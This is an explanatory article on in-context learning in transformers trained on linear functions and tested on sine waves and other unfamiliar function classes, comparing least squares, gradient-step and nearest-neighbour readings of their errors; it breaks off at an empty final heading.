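# In-context learners tested on sine waves and other unfamiliar functions, and what their errors show about learned algorithms

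## How a model learns a function from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to learn a task from examples in its input while the model stays fixed. Much of the detailed research on it uses small regression problems, in which the task is a numerical function and the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, trains on millions of these problems, each with a different function. It then receives a few pairs from a new function and predicts the output for one more input.

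Suppose a model was trained only on linear functions, in the simplest case straight lines through the origin with different slopes. At test time, it receives points from a sine wave, with inputs 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and outputs 0.48, 0.84, 1.00, 0.91 and 0.60, and has to predict the output for 3. It will very probably miss the correct value, 0.14, because none of its training functions turned back down. The value it predicts instead is more informative than the fact that it missed. The best-fitting line through the origin gives 1.29, so a model that outputs 1.29 has fitted a line correctly, and its error comes entirely from applying a sound method to the wrong kind of data, whereas a model that outputs −4 has done something other than fit the best line.

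Good predictions on familiar problems don't settle what a model has learned, because very different computations can agree on every linear function of the usual size and differ on other functions. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested a case close to the one above. It gave one-dimensional models points from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine, and the model trained only on linear functions roughly followed the line of best fit. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tested TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open language model, on sine waves, partly to check for "algorithmic breakdown". A wrong answer doesn't establish a breakdown by itself, though, since a model that fits lines correctly would also get the sine wave wrong.

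### Training and prompting

A transformer turns one sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) into another. In a language model, each input vector represents a word or part of a word, and the outputs give probabilities for what comes next. In the regression experiments, the vectors hold the numbers of the problem directly. The transformer processes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which contains an operation called attention. At every position in the sequence, attention computes a similarity score with each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions hold. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. No position can use information from later ones, so the prediction after three examples can depend only on those examples and the query, which is the new input whose output the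 model must predict.

Training changes the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine how each layer behaves, but prompting does not. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes an in-context prediction as ŷ = T_θ(C, x), where C is the set of context examples, x is the query and θ stands for the parameters. New examples change C but not θ. On Zhao's account, the parameters store a general procedure learned in training, and the temporary values inside the layers store information about the task from the current prompt. This account is helpful, but tests on sine waves raise doubt about whether the parameters really hold a general procedure.

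The term "in-context learning" became familiar through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented the language model GPT-3. Its few-shot tests put as many worked examples into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, without updating the model's parameters. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the ability with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien", which a good model follows with "dog". This success is hard to interpret because a language model's training text already contains plenty of French and English. The model may learn the task from the prompt, or it may only use the prompt to identify a task it learned in training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) makes the same distinction between learning novel tasks and recovering old ones. Regression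 problems help separate the two because the experimenter decides exactly which functions go into training.

### The standard experiment

Garg and colleagues set up the experiment that most later work copies. For linear functions it runs as follows.

1. Sample a function. It has the form f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, and each of the 20 weights comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
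2. Sample the inputs, up to 41 vectors of 20 numbers each, from the same normal distribution, and compute f for each.
3. Interleave inputs and outputs into one sequence: x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on. An output is a single number, so zeros pad it to the length of an input.
4. At each input, have the model predict the output from the pairs before it, and average the squared errors over all positions. A single sequence therefore gives practice with no examples, one example, two examples and so on up to 40.
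5. Adjust the parameters to reduce that error, using 64 fresh sequences per step, for 500,000 steps.
6. Freeze the parameters and test on newly sampled functions.

The model used the same design as GPT-2, an earlier language model, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It started from random parameters and never trained on text. Garg and colleagues began training with inputs that varied in only 5 of the 20 dimensions and with 11 pairs per sequence, then added one dimension and two pairs every 2,000 steps until they reached the full problem. This curriculum made training much faster but hardly affected the final accuracy. Training on the 20-dimensional problem took about seven hours on one graphics card.

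The error is scaled so that a model that always answers zero scores 1. With 20 examples there are 20 equations for 20 unknown weights, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, recovers the function exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. With fewer than 20 examples, no method can recover the function in full, but the transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, which is the best possible method for this problem. Simpler rules, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest context inputs, did far worse.

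Garg and colleagues tested whether the model had stored the functions from its training and looked up the closest one. Training exposed the model to 32 million weight vectors, and even the best match among 32 million random ones would leave an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the error they measured. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The best match among those would leave an error of about 0.5, yet the model was nearly as accurate as the original. These results rule out lookup, but they don't show that the model's computation would work on any data, because all of the tests used inputs and weights of the usual size.

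### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the context examples. Let X be the table with one row per context input, and y the column of outputs. Setting the derivative of the total squared error to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the prediction for a query x is ŵ·x. With fewer examples than dimensions many weight vectors fit perfectly and the inverse doesn't exist. The usual convention, which Garg and colleagues follow, is to take the shortest of the vectors that fit.

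Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of w, which pulls the weights toward zero. As Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, write it, the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is least squares again. A positive λ helps when the outputs contain noise, because it stops the fit from chasing the noise.

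Gradient descent reaches a fit by small corrections. It starts from some w, computes the direction in which the average error falls fastest, and moves a little that way. With k examples, and half the mean squared error as the quantity to reduce, one step is

w′ = w − (η/k) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size. Starting from w = 0, a single step gives w′ = (η/k) Σ yᵢxᵢ, a plain average of inputs weighted by their outputs. Many small steps lead to the least-squares answer. One step usually doesn't, and it depends heavily on the scale of the inputs. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show that with many examples and η = 1 a single step from zero yields roughly Λw in place of w, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For inputs with variance 1 in every direction, Λ is the identity and the step works. Triple the inputs and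 the estimated weights come out about nine times too large, while least squares still recovers w exactly.

In one dimension, least squares finds the slope by dividing the sum of the products of input and output by the sum of the squared inputs. For the five sine points, these sums are 5.89 and 13.75, which gives a slope of about 0.43 and a prediction of 1.29 at the input 3. Ridge regression with λ = 1 divides by 14.75 instead and predicts 1.20. One gradient step from zero with η = 0.1 predicts 0.35. The true value is 0.14, so the gradient step, the crudest of the three methods, comes closest. It does so only because its step size happens to be small, so a low error on a sine wave doesn't show that a method is a better linear learner.

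A transformer can carry out such methods. Akyürek and colleagues constructed parameters that implement a gradient step and ridge regression, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction for the exact least-squares solution with a single input variable. Tests on unfamiliar data are one way to find out whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

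### Three kinds of shift

A new function is not automatically an unfamiliar one. If the test weights come from the same distribution as the training weights, the task is new but nothing has shifted, as *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) points out. Real departures from training come in three kinds:

- Function-class shift: the test functions have a form absent from training. For example, a model trained on y = w·x receives points from a sine wave, or from a quadratic function, one of the classes in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024).
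- Task shift: the functions keep their form, but their parameters leave the trained range, as when a linear model meets weights three times larger than usual.
- Input shift: the inputs change in range, scale or direction, as when every input is three times larger than in training.

Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues call any change in the distribution of functions a "task shift", which would also include the sine wave, and they treat a change in the query alone as a separate category.

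Garg and colleagues tested their linear model on several task and input shifts. These are its errors with 40 context examples, where least squares has an error of 0:

| Change at test time | Kind of shift | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0006 |
| Weights multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | Task | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | Input | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |
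| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | Input | 0.00057 |
| Context inputs all share one pattern of signs, the query doesn't | Input | 0.004 |
| Query repeats one of the context inputs | Input | 0.0005 |

The subspace result is impressive because inputs in training almost never lined up in this way, and a method that couldn't handle redundant examples would have done poorly. The shared-sign test puts the query in a different region from all the examples, so any method that relies on nearby points would fail. When the query pointed in a direction that the examples gave no information about, the model predicted a value close to zero, as it should.

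Two further tests gave more mixed evidence. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped improving. When the outputs contained noise, it followed least squares closely except near 20 examples, and it reproduced the double-descent peak, a spike in the error of a linear fit when the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions. Ridge regression with a suitable λ would have avoided the peak, but the model had trained only on noise-free data, which did not favor that method. Because the peak is a flaw of least squares, reproducing it is in some ways better evidence that the model uses the same method than matching least squares where it succeeds.

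The rows on scale support the opposite conclusion. Multiplying all the inputs by 3 makes no difference to least squares, yet it raised the transformer's error from 0.0006 to 0.58. Multiplying the weights by 3 raised the error about 46-fold, and the larger outputs could explain at most a factor of 9. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) disputes even the milder claim that changing the distribution of functions does little harm, and reports dramatic losses.

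None of these tests gave the model trained on linear functions a nonlinear one, such as a sine wave. The study came closest to changing the function class when it took a model trained on small neural networks and tested it on linear functions. The model's error fell from 0.34 with 20 examples to 0.01 with 100. An actual network of that design, trained on the same examples, improved about as fast at first but ended lower, at 0.003. The test was a gentle one, because linear functions already belonged to the training class. The networks consisted of units that compute max(0, w·x), and max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x) equals w·x.

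### Two readings of the same model

A model like this may have learned a learning procedure, meaning a fixed rule, such as least squares, that turns any set of context examples into a predictor. If so, its mistakes on a sine wave are the ones that rule would make. Alternatively, the model may have learned a narrow heuristic that predicts well on the training distribution but follows no learning procedure valid beyond it. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) draws a related contrast between "specialized" and "general-purpose" solutions, and the same model design can learn either, depending on how varied its training tasks were.

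The evidence is mixed on whether transformers learn in context by running standard numerical algorithms. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) varied the scale of inputs and functions and found that trained transformers behaved much like gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer became unreliable on unfamiliar regression targets, while gradient descent did not, and concludes that transformers are not performing standard numerical algorithms. An intermediate possibility is that a network of limited size carries out least squares accurately for inputs of the scale it trained on and loses precision outside that range, much as Garg and colleagues' model did when they rescaled its inputs.

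The first reading makes definite predictions. After the five sine points, a model that follows least squares must output about 1.29, and one that follows ridge regression with λ = 1 must output about 1.20. A narrow heuristic could output any number, including 1.29, so testing the first reading requires comparing the model's outputs on many sets of points with each procedure's predictions and with the sine wave.

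## What a correct linear learner does on a sine wave

Even a perfect linear learner gets a sine wave wrong, so the useful test is whether a model's outputs match the slope and error that such a learner must produce. A short calculation gives both.

### The best line through a sine wave

Let the inputs spread evenly between −π and π, and let the target function be sin(kx), where k is a whole number that counts the full waves in that range. Write E[·] for an average over the inputs. A line y = wx then has the average squared error

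error(w) = E[sin²(kx)] − 2w·E[x sin(kx)] + w²·E[x²].

The first average is 1/2 and the last is π²/3. Integration by parts gives the middle one, which is 1 for k = 1, −1/2 for k = 2 and 1/3 for k = 3: in general 1/k, with a sign that alternates. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best slope,

w* = E[x sin(kx)] / E[x²] = ±3/(π²k),

and putting that slope back into the first formula gives the error that remains, 1/2 − 3/(π²k²).

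| Target function | Slope of the best line | Error of the best line | Error of always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.5 |
| sin 2x | −0.152 | 0.424 | 0.5 |
| sin 3x | 0.101 | 0.466 | 0.5 |
| cos x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A perfect linear learner removes about 61% of the error on one full wave, 15% on two and 7% on three. On faster waves, it is barely better than a model that ignores its examples.

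The best line for sin 2x has a negative slope, even though the curve rises through the origin. This is because inputs far from zero have more influence on the slope, and the outer half-waves have the opposite sign to x. Least squares would find the negative slope given enough examples, but a model that simply continued the trend near the origin would give a positive one.

The slope for a cosine is zero because the cosine has the same value at x and −x, so each product x·cos(kx) on the right cancels one on the left. An intercept wouldn't help, since the cosine averages zero over the range. A shifted wave, sin(x + φ), has slope 0.304·cos φ and error 0.5 − 0.304·cos²φ. If an experiment draws its phases at random, the correct linear learner's average error is 0.348, and comparing a model's error with 0.196, the value for an unshifted sine, would make the model look worse than it is.

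The value 0.196 is also the minimum average error for any predictor that is linear in the query, whatever its slope. A model with a lower average error on sin x must therefore make predictions that are nonlinear in the query. An error above 0.196 is harder to interpret, because even least squares has a slightly higher error when there are few examples. With n examples, its error is roughly 0.196 + 0.26/n, or about 0.21 when n = 20.

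All of these numbers depend on the input range. Over inputs from −1 to 1, the best slope for sin x is 0.904 and the error is 0.0006, because that part of the curve is almost straight. A linear learner can therefore pass a sine test on a narrow range without any ability to handle sines. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes more generally that a linear model has a better chance of looking correct over a narrow range. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of x², where the best line is flat for inputs from −1 to 1, has slope 1 for inputs from 0 to 1, and has slope −1 for inputs from −1 to 0.

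### Why the error can peak

Least squares has a second signature, the double-descent peak, which Garg and colleagues' transformer reproduced on noisy linear data. A one-dimensional example shows the cause. With a single example (x₁, y₁), the line through the origin that fits it has slope y₁/x₁. Suppose the true function is y = 0.5x, the example has input 0.1, and noise raises its output from 0.05 to 0.35. The fitted slope is then 3.5, and the prediction at the input 3 is 10.5 instead of 1.5. With the same noise, an input closer to zero makes the error larger, and the average squared error over all possible first examples is infinite. More examples fix this because the slope's denominator becomes a sum of squared inputs, which is rarely close to zero.

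A noise-free sin x is an exception in one dimension. The slope fitted to a single example, sin(x₁)/x₁, never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the average error is finite, though at about 0.81 it is worse than predicting zero. The slope for a cosine is unbounded, and one example at x₁ = 0.1 gives 9.95.

With many dimensions the trouble comes when the number of examples n is close to the number of dimensions d. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the mechanism. When d − 1 examples are already in place, most of the next input lies in directions that they cover, and only a small part points in the one remaining direction. To fit the new output exactly, noise included, the learner has to put a large weight on that small part. For standard normal inputs, true weights w and noise of variance σ², the expected error beyond the noise itself is approximately

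(1 − n/d)·|w|² + σ²·n/(d − n) when n < d, and σ²·d/(n − d) when n > d.

In Garg and colleagues' noisy test, d is 20, σ² is 1 and |w|² is about 20. If error is scaled so that always answering zero scores 1, the formulas give an error that falls from 0.55 with 10 examples to 0.40 with 15, rises to 1.00 with 19, then falls to 0.10 with 30 and 0.05 with 40.

A nonlinear target such as a sine wave can produce the peak even without noise in the outputs. The part of a sine that the best line misses is uncorrelated with the inputs, so it acts like noise for a linear learner. A least-squares learner that receives clean values of sin(w·x) in 20 dimensions should therefore do especially badly near 20 examples. Nakkiran adds that the learner's systematic error can also grow with more examples when the target is nonlinear.

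A model that shows such a peak is probably computing something close to plain least squares. The absence of a peak is much weaker evidence about what the model computes. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty produces no peak, and neither does a single gradient step, because it never divides by anything that depends on the examples. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is also not expected when training stops early. The position of a spike matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional problems and found a spike when the test prompts were longer than the training prompts, which held 40, 70 or 100 examples. A double-descent peak would not appear there, and they suspect the spike came from the model's position markers, which training had never adjusted for the later positions.

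### Separating scale from shape

Moving from lines to a sine wave changes the function's shape and often widens the input range beyond that used in training. Least squares doesn't have to be adjusted for the wider range, but a single gradient step does.

With many examples, one step from w = 0 gives the slope η·E[xy]. For a line with slope a this is η·E[x²]·a, so the step is correct only when η = 1/E[x²]. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, E[x²] is 1/3 and the right step size is 3. (With only ten examples per prompt the best value is slightly lower, about 2.8.)

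Now keep the step size at 3 and spread the inputs between −π and π. E[x²] rises to π²/3, and the step overestimates the slope of every linear function by a factor of π², or about 9.9. On y = x it has an error of about 259. On sin x it gives a slope of 3 × 1 = 3, and the error is

0.5 − 2·3·1 + 9·π²/3 ≈ 24.1,

which is 48 times the error of predicting zero. Only 0.196 of the 24.1 comes from the shape of the sine. The other 23.9 comes from the step size, and the same learner would have failed on a straight line over those inputs. An experimenter who tested only the sine could easily conclude that the unfamiliar function had caused a breakdown.

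Two controls remove this confound. One tests a linear function on the same wide inputs, which isolates the effect of scale. The other rescales the sine to fit the trained range. On inputs from −1 to 1, sin(πx) makes one full wave, and the gradient step with size 3 gives exactly the best linear fit, with a slope of 3/π ≈ 0.955 and an error of 0.196. For the five sine points from the earlier example, changing the step size from η = 0.1 to η = 3 raises the prediction at the input 3 from 0.35 to 10.6.

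### A gradient step inside an attention layer

The gradient step matters here because simple trained models use it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, by von Oswald and colleagues, shows how a single layer of linear attention can perform this step. Linear attention uses raw similarity scores as weights, without the softmax function that ordinary attention applies to them.

1. Each example enters as one vector that holds both xᵢ and yᵢ. The query enters as a vector that holds x and a zero in the place of the output.
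2. The similarity score between an example and the query uses only the inputs, and equals xᵢ·x.
3. Each example contributes −yᵢ, multiplied by its score.
4. The layer adds up these contributions, multiplies the sum by η/n, and writes the result in the query's empty place, which then holds −(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).
5. A final change of sign gives the prediction.

The result equals w′·x, where w′ = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero. If the starting weights W₀ are not zero, each example contributes its current error, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, in place of −yᵢ. Stacking several such layers gives several gradient steps.

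A construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. To test whether training reaches them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on noise-free linear functions, with ten input dimensions, ten examples and input coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They chose the step size that minimized gradient descent's error on 10,000 tasks, then compared gradient descent with the trained layer on 10,000 new ones. The errors were the same, and their linear functions pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Averaging the trained parameters with the constructed ones, after correcting for overall scale, also left the error unchanged. This check is stronger than comparing outputs, because averaging two unrelated sets of parameters would usually increase the error.

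They then varied the input range at test time, up to twice its trained width. The errors of the trained layer and the gradient step rose along the same curve. The step size suited inputs between −1 and 1 but was far too large for wider ones. With many examples, doubling the range makes the resulting weights about four times too large. The two also behaved alike when the target functions had larger weights, and when the inputs came from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions. Deeper stacks of layers matched a modified form of gradient descent well near the training range and less closely far outside it.

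In this experiment, the model's failure outside the training range is evidence that it uses a specific learning procedure, because the procedure failed by the same amount. The procedure is a fixed rule that accepts any set of examples, but it is a poor one and somewhat like a narrow heuristic, because it finds the right line only for inputs of one scale.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that training has nowhere better to go with this design. For standard normal inputs and noisy linear targets, the parameters with the lowest possible training error make the layer perform one gradient step. Ridge regression would be more accurate, but it requires inverting a matrix that depends on the examples, which one linear attention layer can't do. More surprisingly, the result survives when the training functions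 themselves are nonlinear, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the outputs leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. The functions sin(w·x) with normally distributed weights satisfy both conditions. Training this layer on sine waves would therefore still produce a gradient step for linear regression, with a different step size at most. Its failure on sines reflects the limits of the design and would occur however varied its training had been. (Von Oswald and colleagues' own sine-wave experiment put an additional network in front of the attention layer, which lifts this limit.)

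Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, worked out what the layer's error should be on targets of the form f(w·x), with normally distributed inputs in very many dimensions. They split f into its best linear approximation and a remainder. Linear attention learns the linear part, and the remainder raises the error exactly as random noise in the outputs would. Their simulations with sin(w·x) in 64 dimensions matched those of a linear target with more noise. When w·x has variance 1, the linear part of the sine has slope e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, and the remainder has an average square of 0.064. Neither more training data nor more varied tasks can bring the error below 0.064. The layer can't learn anything about a function with no linear part, such as a cosine, even with a longer prompt.

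### A theorem for arbitrary outputs

Zhang and colleagues analyzed a model trained only on lines and then tested on something else. Their theorem comes close to proving that a trained model behaves like a correct linear learner on a sine wave, but it has several conditions.

- The model is a single layer of linear attention, and training begins from small parameters of a particular form.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average error over an unlimited supply of prompts. Each prompt holds N noise-free examples of a linear function with standard normal weights, and the inputs are normal with mean 0 and covariance matrix Λ.
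- At test time, the M examples and the query are independent draws from one distribution of input-output pairs. The inputs must have the same normal distribution as in training. The outputs may depend on the inputs in any way, as long as a few averages are finite.

Under these conditions training converges to the best parameters that the layer can have, and the model predicts

ŷ = x·Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)·I)/N,

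where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the individual inputs. The expected squared error is then the error of the best linear fit, plus a term that shrinks like 1/M, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N².

With many test examples, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches E[yx], and with long training prompts, Γ approaches Λ. The prediction therefore approaches x·Λ⁻¹E[yx], which is the formula for the best linear fit. This argument does not require y to be a linear function of x.

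For a sine in one dimension with standard normal inputs and N = M = 40, the theorem gives a total error of about 0.073. Most of this, 0.064, is the error of the best linear fit, which even a perfect linear learner would make. The 1/M term adds 0.008 and the 1/N² term adds 0.001. The 1/N² term doesn't shrink with a longer test prompt, because the model learned from prompts of finite length and so slightly underestimates every slope.

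Zhang and colleagues say the model tolerates shifts of this kind, meaning that it does about as well as the best line. On sin 3x, the best line is hardly better than always predicting zero. The theorem also places a strict condition on the inputs. The layer is as sensitive to scale as any fixed gradient step, so the theorem doesn't cover a model trained on standard normal inputs and then tested on a sine over a wider range.

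Training on inputs of many scales doesn't solve the problem for a single layer, because no fixed correction suits every prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for every input dimension in every prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and showed that even with unlimited examples the average prediction is a third of the correct value. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found that adding linear attention layers greatly improves performance when the input covariance changes between prompts, even if the context is unlimited.

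Full transformers are less sensitive to input scale, but large changes still hurt their predictions. The GPT-2-style models that Zhang and colleagues trained on a fixed input variance handled random variances at test time, but not when those variances were 4 or 9 times larger. Models trained on random variances did better on those prompts but still fell short of least squares when the variances were 9 times larger. If such a transformer makes errors on a wide-range sine, the cause could be the scale of the inputs, the shape of the function or both, and only the controls can separate them.

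### What four procedures predict

Instead of using least squares or a gradient step, a model might treat every prompt as one of its training tasks. Ridge regression is a mild version of this, since it is the best possible predictor when the weights come from a normal distribution centered on zero and the outputs contain noise. It shrinks the weights toward zero, but the effect fades as examples accumulate. With 20 inputs between −π and π and λ = 1, it lowers the slope by only about 1.5%. A stronger prior gives zero probability to functions outside the training set, and no number of examples can change that. If all the training slopes lay between 1 and 2, a learner with this prior would choose a slope of 1 on a sine wave, because that is the closest one available.

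Another candidate, the nearest-neighbor smoother, doesn't fit a line. It predicts a weighted average of the context outputs, giving most weight to examples whose inputs are close to the query. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) describes the classic version, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, where the weight of example i is proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Softmax attention computes its weights in a very similar way, but learns its measure of closeness during training. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) points out that softmax attention can narrow its window to the nearest examples, while linear attention can't, because rescaling its parameters leaves the relative weights unchanged. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that training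 can lead a single softmax layer to the extreme case of copying the nearest example's output.

A softmax layer can be exact on every linear function and still not predict a straight line when its examples come from a sine wave. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares softmax and linear attention on linear regression with very long prompts. If the inputs are one-dimensional and standard normal, and each example's weight is proportional to exp(xᵢx), then with unlimited examples the weighted inputs follow a normal distribution centered on the query x. The weighted average of the outputs is then exactly ax for the line y = ax, but for a sine wave it is 0.607·sin x, a flattened sine. Its average error is 0.067, close to the 0.064 of the best line, 0.607x, but at the input 3 the flattened sine predicts 0.09 and the best line predicts 1.82.

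The table compares the four procedures. The error columns apply when there are many examples with inputs between −π and π. The last column uses the five sine points from the earlier example, where the correct value is 0.14.

| Procedure | Prediction on sin x | Error on sin x | Error on sin 2x | Error on cos x | Prediction at 3 from five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.304x | 0.196 | 0.424 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
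| One gradient step with size 3 | 3x | 24.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 10.6 |
| Strong prior on slopes from 1 to 2 | x | 1.79 | 4.79 | 3.79 | 3.00 |
| Nearest neighbor | Close to sin x | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.60 |

Least squares and the badly scaled gradient step both predict zero in the cosine column, so testing on a cosine can't distinguish them. On sin x, they differ by a factor of more than 100.

Nearest neighbor, the simplest of the four rules, does best on every sine wave. With 20 random examples, its error on sin x is about 0.03, well below the lowest error any line can reach. But it did far worse than least squares on the 20-dimensional linear problems of Garg and colleagues, because in 20 dimensions even the nearest example is usually far away. If two models train on lines and one gets a much lower error on a sine wave, that model probably learned less about fitting lines.

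## Models trained on one kind of function and tested on another

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers one layer of linear attention, so it doesn't settle what a full transformer does with an unfamiliar function class. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, by Qixun Wang and colleagues, tested this on GPT-2 models that started from random parameters. The design followed Garg and colleagues, with 20-dimensional standard normal inputs, and the test prompts held up to 100 context examples. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of three function classes:

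- linear functions, y = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀
- quadratic functions, y = w₁x₁² + … + w₂₀x₂₀², with no products of different coordinates
- two-layer ReLU networks, which add up units of the form max(0, u·x) with random weights.

They then gave every model prompts from all three classes. As a baseline, they used gradient descent to fit a linear function, quadratic function or two-layer network to the context examples in the test prompts.

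Each transformer reached an error near zero on the function class it was trained on. On the other classes, once the prompt held enough examples, its error approached that of a function from its training class fitted by gradient descent. The transformer trained on linear functions, for example, was about as accurate on ReLU networks as a linear function fitted to the same examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that a transformer fits the prompt with a function from its training class, even when the examples come from another class.

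The model's design can't explain these failures, because a model with the same design learned quadratic functions when trained on them. Design does limit a transformer built only from linear attention. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that, with normally distributed inputs, such a transformer can't beat the best linear model on any target function, however many layers it has.

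### What each class can fit

How much we can learn from the matching errors depends on how well each class of functions can fit the others. For standard normal inputs, any coordinate multiplied by the square of any coordinate averages to zero, so the best linear fit to one of these quadratic functions is zero everywhere, as it was for the cosine. The best quadratic fit to a linear function is also zero. A linear learner can fit a ReLU unit better, because max(0, a) equals a/2 + |a|/2 and the first term is linear.

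The table gives the lowest error that each class can reach, averaged over random targets and scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1.

| Class fitted | Linear target | Quadratic target | ReLU network target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

When the prompt is long, the linear-trained transformer's agreement with the linear baseline on quadratic targets is weak evidence, because a model that ignored its examples and always answered zero would also be close to the baseline. Least squares does worse than always answering zero, with an error of about 2 after 40 examples and 1.3 after 100, since it keeps fitting weights to a target with no linear part. The ReLU targets are a better test because a correct linear learner has to remove half of the error on them, which it can't do without using the examples.

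### The peak at 20 examples

The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also had a double-descent peak on unfamiliar classes, where error spiked when the prompt held exactly 20 examples. This peak is stronger evidence of what the models learned than the matching errors are, because many rules reach the same error on a long prompt but few spike at 20 examples. A rule that always answers zero, for example, has no spike.

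Nothing in training favored a peak in error at 20 examples. Fitting 20 examples exactly gives perfect predictions on the noise-free functions used in training, but it produces extreme weights on an unfamiliar function. A transformer whose error peaks on unfamiliar functions is therefore making a mistake that training never exposed, at the same number of examples as least squares. The quadratic-trained model's error also peaks at 20 examples because it too has 20 weights to find, one for each squared coordinate.

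The double-descent curve, in which error rises and then falls as the model grows, also appears in random forests and two-layer neural networks, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling it unique to linear regression. For linear attention, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) reports that error peaks when the number of training samples is about the square of the input dimension, which is the number of parameters the layer has to learn. In 20 dimensions, that would be 400 samples. The peaks in linear models occur when the fit has as many free parameters as data points. The location of a peak therefore matters more than its existence, and a spike at 20 context examples suggests that the transformer is fitting 20 parameters to the prompt.

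### The settings of the baseline

The baseline used by Wang and colleagues is gradient descent run for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.001, which may not be enough to reach the least-squares solution, depending on details they don't report. Suppose the weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error averaged over the examples. In a direction where the inputs have an average square of 1, the fit then covers about 86% of the distance to the least-squares solution. With 100 examples of a noise-free linear function, its error would still be about 5% of the error from always predicting zero, while least squares would have no error.

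The difference is much larger near 20 examples. The peak comes from directions that the examples barely cover, where gradient descent moves slowly. In a direction where the inputs have an average square of 0.01, the same 1,000 steps cover only 2% of the distance. The baseline should therefore have little or no peak, consistent with the point about early stopping in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. If the loss sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, the fit gets much closer to least squares on long prompts, but its peak would still be much smaller than that of least squares. A transformer with a sharp peak at 20 examples would then resemble exact least squares more than the gradient descent it supposedly matches.

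The baseline is even less definite for the two-layer networks. Gradient descent can produce different fits depending on the starting weights, step size and number of steps, so the transformer has no single correct fit to match.

### Equal errors and different predictions

Wang and colleagues compared average errors rather than individual predictions. Two predictors with nearly the same error can make very different predictions, as the best line and the flattened sine did in the previous section, so a matching error alone can't show which function a transformer has computed.

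Error alone can show that a predictor matches the best linear function in one case, when the predictor is itself linear in the query. Its error then equals that of the best linear function plus a penalty that grows with the distance between their weights, so if its error equals the minimum, the predictions must agree. But a GPT-2 model's output may not be linear in the query when its examples come from a ReLU network. A simple check would be to hold the examples fixed, vary the query and measure the average squared difference between the transformer's outputs and the fitted function's.

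### Training on all three classes

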